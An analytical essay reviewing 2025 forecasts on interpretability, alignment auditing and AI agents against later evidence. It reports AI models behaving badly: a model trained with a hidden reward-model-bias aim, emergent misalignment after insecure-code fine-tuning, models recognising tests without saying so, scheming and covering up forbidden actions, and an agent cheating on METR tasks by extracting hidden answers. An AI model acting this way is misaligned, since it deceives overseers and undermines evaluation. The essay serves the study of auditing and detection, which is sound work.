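Four teams investigated, and three found the aim. Bricken mentioned the two interpretability teams, which both succeeded, one of them in 90 minutes of the three days allowed. He left out the team that failed, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would. The successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data. The game shows that deeper access helps a great deal. It is weaker evidence that interpretability in particular helps, because anyone who can search the training data can find documents about chocolate and reward models, which are a very large clue.

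Bricken also said that a version of Claude equipped with interpretability tools could play the game from start to finish and win. The agent looked at which features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and noticed one for reward-model bias and another for chocolate. It then asked the model it was auditing for a good ingredient for tomato soup, and the model suggested chocolate. In one run, the agent invented a news report that AIs love giving financial advice, then asked about volcanoes, and the model gave financial advice.

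Two months later, Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. So Bricken's statement was true, but a listener might reasonably have taken it to mean that the agent usually succeeded.

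If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but an auditor who doesn't know the flaw would still have to recognise the correct report among nine wrong ones. This may be why pooling runs helps less than one might hope. Bricken had anticipated a similar problem when he told Patel that checking the work of a hundred agents might become harder than getting them to produce it.

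Better tools have since made the auditing game easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from that description. Agents with this tool beat the alternatives on a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models. They could also succeed without the training data, which answers part of the doubt about the 2025 result.

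### Are simple probes enough?

In both interviews Patel pressed Bricken on whether these methods were necessary. A linear probe is much simpler than an autoencoder. To build one, researchers collect examples of, say, honest and dishonest answers and fit a weighted sum of the model's activations that separates them. In 2025 Patel compared circuit tracing to explaining the outcome of the Second World War through particle physics rather than through who had more weapons and what each side wanted.

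Bricken's main answer, both times, was that a probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for. In 2024 Patel pointed out that somebody has to label an autoencoder's features too. Bricken replied that the labels come afterwards, so an autoencoder can find a strange feature that no one had imagined. His example was three features for Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and numbers. Two were easy to explain, but the third puzzled the team until a colleague realised that it fired on Base64 that decodes into ordinary characters. This supports Bricken's point, because no one would have built a probe for that feature, but it also supports Patel's, because the team needed a colleague with unusual knowledge to understand it.

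In 2025 Bricken's example was emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or saying that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, so Bricken's remark that it "becomes a Nazi" was a simplification. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

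Bricken thought most people would have failed to predict this, and used it to argue for going in with "eyes wide open". That is a good argument for a broad search but a weaker one for interpretability, because, as Bricken told Patel, the researchers had discovered the problem by asking the model a lot of different questions. Stronger support for interpretability came a month after the interview, when OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a sparse autoencoder had picked out a "toxic persona" feature. Turning the feature up made such a model behave worse, and turning it down made it behave better. But by then the researchers already knew there was a problem to look for.

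Patel's objection has held up well for dangers that researchers can already name. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts. By December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, said the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's own work on whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested, where pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods.

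Bricken wanted labs to use probes, interviews and circuit work. He compared probes to a polygraph, interviews to a therapist and circuit work to a neurosurgeon. Douglas answered the war analogy by saying that particle physics wouldn't explain Churchill, but a look inside Churchill's brain might show whether he was being honest in a given conversation. A probe might be enough for that, since it is a much smaller job than explaining the war. The case for more elaborate tools is that they might find dangers nobody has listed.

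### Interpretability in safety decisions

Anthropic now uses such tools before it releases a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The method's training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the activations but did not directly reward truthful descriptions. A fluent description could therefore still be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

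Interpretability is also used to investigate incidents. In 2025 Bricken told Patel that Anthropic couldn't say exactly why Claude Opus would scheme to protect animal welfare when Sonnet wouldn't. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that such questions had become pressing, because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to concentrate on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes. He also warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", changing a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

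Researchers are still working on the basic tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its reasoning, but asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

In May 2025 Bricken described the ideal as an "enumerative safety case", in which researchers could almost prove that a model would behave in particular ways. If that wasn't ready in time, they would use whatever they had, such as the feature check that had helped win the auditing game. By late 2026 labs were still far from the ideal but were using much better versions of that fallback, and the leading teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both stopped making complete reverse-engineering their main aim.

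Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a company's safety case. A central claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the finished ones. It states these supporting claims as probabilities too, using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Interpretability can strengthen this kind of argument, especially by detecting when models recognise a test, but the argument still rests on judgements of probability.

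METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was only partly persuaded. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

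Limited capability becomes less reassuring as models get stronger. Bricken's refusal in 2024 concerned a model so capable that approval would have to depend on knowing what it was doing internally. The tools of 2026 can catch some hidden problems, but they still can't show that an auditor has found them all.

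## Agents and white-collar work: the forecasts of May 2025 against events to December 2026

METR's reassurance was based on what models could not yet do. In May 2025 Patel pressed his guests for dates when that would change, and Bricken told him to hold them accountable. Douglas gave most of the answers, and the table also includes a forecast he made later about continual learning, meaning a model's lasting improvement from experience after its release.

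| Forecast | Deadline | Condition | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | None | Met at about even odds of success, on well-specified tasks |
| An agent applies three chosen effects in Photoshop | May 2026 | None | Not settled |
| Flight booking is "totally solved" | May 2026 | None | Not settled |
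| An agent can click through tax software, but not do taxes with a high degree of trust | May 2026 | Searching email for receipts would take a lab about one person-month of work | Not settled |
| An agent reliably handles receipts for company expenses | End of 2026 | None | Open |
| An agent points out where it is unsure | End of 2026 | Doing so every time would be "somewhat tricky" | Open |
| An agent does a person's full taxes | End of 2026 | Only if a lab cares enough to train for it | Open |
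| Models begin to learn on the job | May 2026 to May 2027 | None | Open |
| Continual learning is solved "in a satisfying way" (later forecast) | End of 2026 | None | Open, but looks unlikely |
| A drop-in white-collar worker exists | Very likely by May 2027, almost certain by May 2030 | None | Open |
| White-collar work is automated even if AI progress stalls | May 2030 | Enough data on each job | Open |
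| Chips for running models run short | 2027 to 2028 | Models become as useful as expected | Open |

### Software agents

The best measure for checking the software forecast is METR's time horizon. METR gives agents a set of software tasks and finds out how long skilled professionals take to do them. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

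METR fits a curve to the results. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, and the two horizons together determine β. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for models released up to the deadline. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

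| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance on a 2-hour task | Chance on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 71% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 85% | 65% |

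Douglas treated a junior engineer's day of work as roughly equivalent to a couple of hours of competent work. By that standard, agents reached this level by the end of 2025, at the early end of his range. Opus 4.6 later had a slightly better than even chance of completing an eight-hour task. METR's human testers averaged about five years' experience, so eight hours of their work should amount to more than a junior engineer's day.

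The forecast looks less secure if "quite competent" means succeeding four times out of five. Of the models METR had measured by May, only Mythos Preview managed two-hour tasks that reliably, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public until June, as Patel noted in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026). METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, which makes them easier than most of an engineer's daily work. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

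Bricken had added that the distribution was "pretty wonky", since an agent could already save him a whole day on boilerplate website code but not on other work. METR found similar unevenness in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again can add nines of reliability only when failures are partly a matter of luck, which doesn't seem to be true of the third that GPT-5 always failed.

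Progress was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March she already thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). She also warned against taking the new numbers literally. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to more than 60, partly because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

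The time-horizon measure became less reliable as models improved. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

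In November METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But models did badly when tasks required judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Douglas had made a similar point in 2025 about good feedback loops.

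Agents also seem to do much shorter tasks inside AI companies than benchmark trends suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these trends with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projected METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on a general capability index, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can do a week of ordinary work.

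The agents can still be useful to engineers. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The pilot covered only one task, with results that were very easy to measure, but it suggests that the newer models also save time for people who stay involved.

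### Computer use and taxes

Douglas expected computer use to follow software because he saw no fundamental difference between the two. A model can take in a screen as tokens and reason about it, and the main difficulty is that clicks and forms are slightly harder than code to turn into a feedback loop. He blamed the lag mostly on priorities, because coding was more valuable and more tractable. He said researchers also prefer problems they respect, and are impressed by a model that beats them at a maths competition but not by one that builds a better Excel model.

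Patel gave several reasons for doubt in June 2025. Computer use, unlike text, had no large body of recorded examples to learn from, and an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. With the group method of training described earlier, a single comparison of eight attempts at such a job would take 16 hours of agent time. A lab can run the attempts in parallel, as Douglas pointed out, but it still has to pay for all of them.

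The Photoshop and flight forecasts are hard to score because Patel and Douglas never agreed how often the agent had to succeed. Forecasting a single success was hardly bold, since Bricken had already watched an early demo plan his camping trip. The forecast was much stronger if "totally solved" meant people could hand over a booking without checking it.

The closest evidence comes from Cotra, who reviewed some similar forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence in August 2026. One was that an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, replies, food and cake. Cotra thought agents could do each part but hadn't seen one do the whole thing, and marked the forecast unclear. Cotra judged that organising a wedding for 100 guests was "very clearly" still out of reach. Organising a party is harder than booking a flight, so neither result shows that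 Douglas was wrong. But if agents had been dependable at ordinary bookings since May, one would expect them to have managed parties fairly soon after.

The evidence from long games is more encouraging. In 2025 Bricken found Claude's attempts to play Pokémon painful to watch and blamed its use of memory. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. So agents had become much better at pursuing a goal through very long series of actions. Mistakes are less serious in a game than in a booking, though, because they waste time but not money.

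Douglas also said he would be "extremely surprised" if there were not at least weakly robust computer-use agents by May 2026, and that he would then lengthen his timelines. He allowed one exception, an "escape patch" in case labs might simply have kept concentrating on software. The evidence doesn't clearly show that his forecast failed, so he needn't lengthen his timelines on this account yet.

It would be hard to defend the forecasts by arguing that labs had ignored computer use. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a whole supply chain of companies that built training environments to teach models to navigate a browser or use Excel. Labs may still have spent far more on coding.

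Patel later made the tax forecast sound bolder than it was. In his June 2025 essay, he wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected an agent that could do the whole job by the end of 2026, from finding receipts to submitting the form. On the podcast, Douglas had repeatedly added "if someone cares about it", and he said a lab would need to train a model to interpret the tax code correctly. Patel complained at the time that this wasn't a real prediction. He had a point, because if the agent fails, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough. The forecast about expense receipts is the better test at the end of 2026 because it had no such condition.

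Patel himself gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes by 2028. The agent would have to do them as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices.

Patel also asked whether, by the end of 2026, an agent would know when to come back with a question, such as whether he had been working at an Airbnb or just staying there. Douglas said yes. The cheating results are weak evidence against this prediction. An agent that quietly extracts a hidden answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one METR task, fails to tell its user that it can't do the job properly. But an agent could hide a shortcut and still ask about a doubtful receipt.

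### Automation without further progress

Douglas and Bricken claimed that white-collar work could be automated even if AI research stopped. Douglas argued that existing algorithms would suffice, given enough of the right data, and Bricken said this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Companies spend so much on salaries, they reasoned, that collecting data and building training tasks for one job after another would easily pay for itself.

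Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of every screen in America. The model would then know enough about office work to attempt long jobs, which are often easier to judge. For example, it is easier to see whether a website stays up and whether people like it than to score each line of its code for quality.

Patel (2025) replied in his June essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that he thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten. It bothered him more that they never improved with practice. His human editors noticed what worked and got better, but the models lost his corrections at the end of each session.

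He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt and then leaves written notes for the next. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become. He had seen something similar with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After compressing a long session into a summary, it would undo an earlier improvement because the summary left out why the improvement had been made.

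Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had made this easy to use. He also argued that most agents failed for other reasons, such as getting confused. If he was right, better models could take over a lot of work before they could learn on the job.

The 2026 evidence can't settle the original argument, because AI progress didn't stall, but it counts somewhat against Douglas and Bricken. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, although the models were much stronger than those of May 2025 and trained on another year's data. One employer's tasks are a small sample, and three and a half of the five years remain.

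A task score can also make a job look closer to automation than it is. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. An employee also has months of knowledge about the firm, whereas METR's human testers started each task with little or no background, so a model that matches them is more like a new contractor.

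### Learning on the job

Douglas had answered part of Patel's objection during the interview. He suspected that models would become incredible at the Dwarkesh Podcast's work if someone built a feedback loop for it. No service built such loops, so models relied on notes they wrote for themselves and read in later sessions. He left open whether notes would be enough or whether each user's feedback would have to change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. He also expected models to start learning on the job within a year or two, and thought the obstacles were more social than technical.

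By early 2026 he was more confident. He predicted on the *No Priors* podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year, a remark reported in gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Others doubted that a solution was necessary. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that larger systems would eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

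New training can overwrite a model's old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Labs can work around this by mixing old material with the new, or by freezing the main model and training a small set of extra weights (low-rank adaptation). They can also give the model a very long context or let it search a database. These methods work well for facts and small adjustments, but less well for a large new skill.

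Google's researchers tried to change the models themselves. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Their later Nested Learning method lets some layers change quickly and others slowly. The model they built with it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. They tested whether it forgot less, but not whether it could learn new skills in a real workplace. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues more optimistically that learning by changing a model's weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

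In August 2026 Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development. Models still carried information between sessions by writing themselves files, and he didn't think they could do whole jobs as well as people until that changed. In late 2025 he had expected labs to release an early version of continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away. If nothing much better appears by the end of 2026, Douglas's forecast will have failed on any ordinary meaning of "solved", though "satisfying" is vague enough for him to dispute that.

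Patel's August predictions also show why a technical solution might not reach everyone at once. A chip runs a model efficiently only when it serves many requests with the same weights. Patel estimated that the most efficient number for a model like DeepSeek V3 was more than 2,400 at a time. A large company might have enough traffic to justify its own constantly updated copy, but one person using a private copy might pay a hundred times as much for computation. A small podcast, Douglas's example, would be among the customers least suited to a private copy. Low-rank adaptation would avoid much of this cost if it worked well enough.

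He also expected continual learning to make customers less willing to switch providers, because leaving would mean losing a model with months of experience of their business. It would weaken safety tests that developers run only before release, since the model would keep changing afterwards. Patel suggested monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

The forecast of a chip shortage in 2027 and 2028 depends on agents becoming useful enough for companies to want huge numbers of them. Douglas therefore advised governments to secure computing power for their countries' companies and to build tests like SWE-bench for other white-collar work. He noted in 2025 that no such test existed for taxes, which is one reason his tax forecasts are hard to score.
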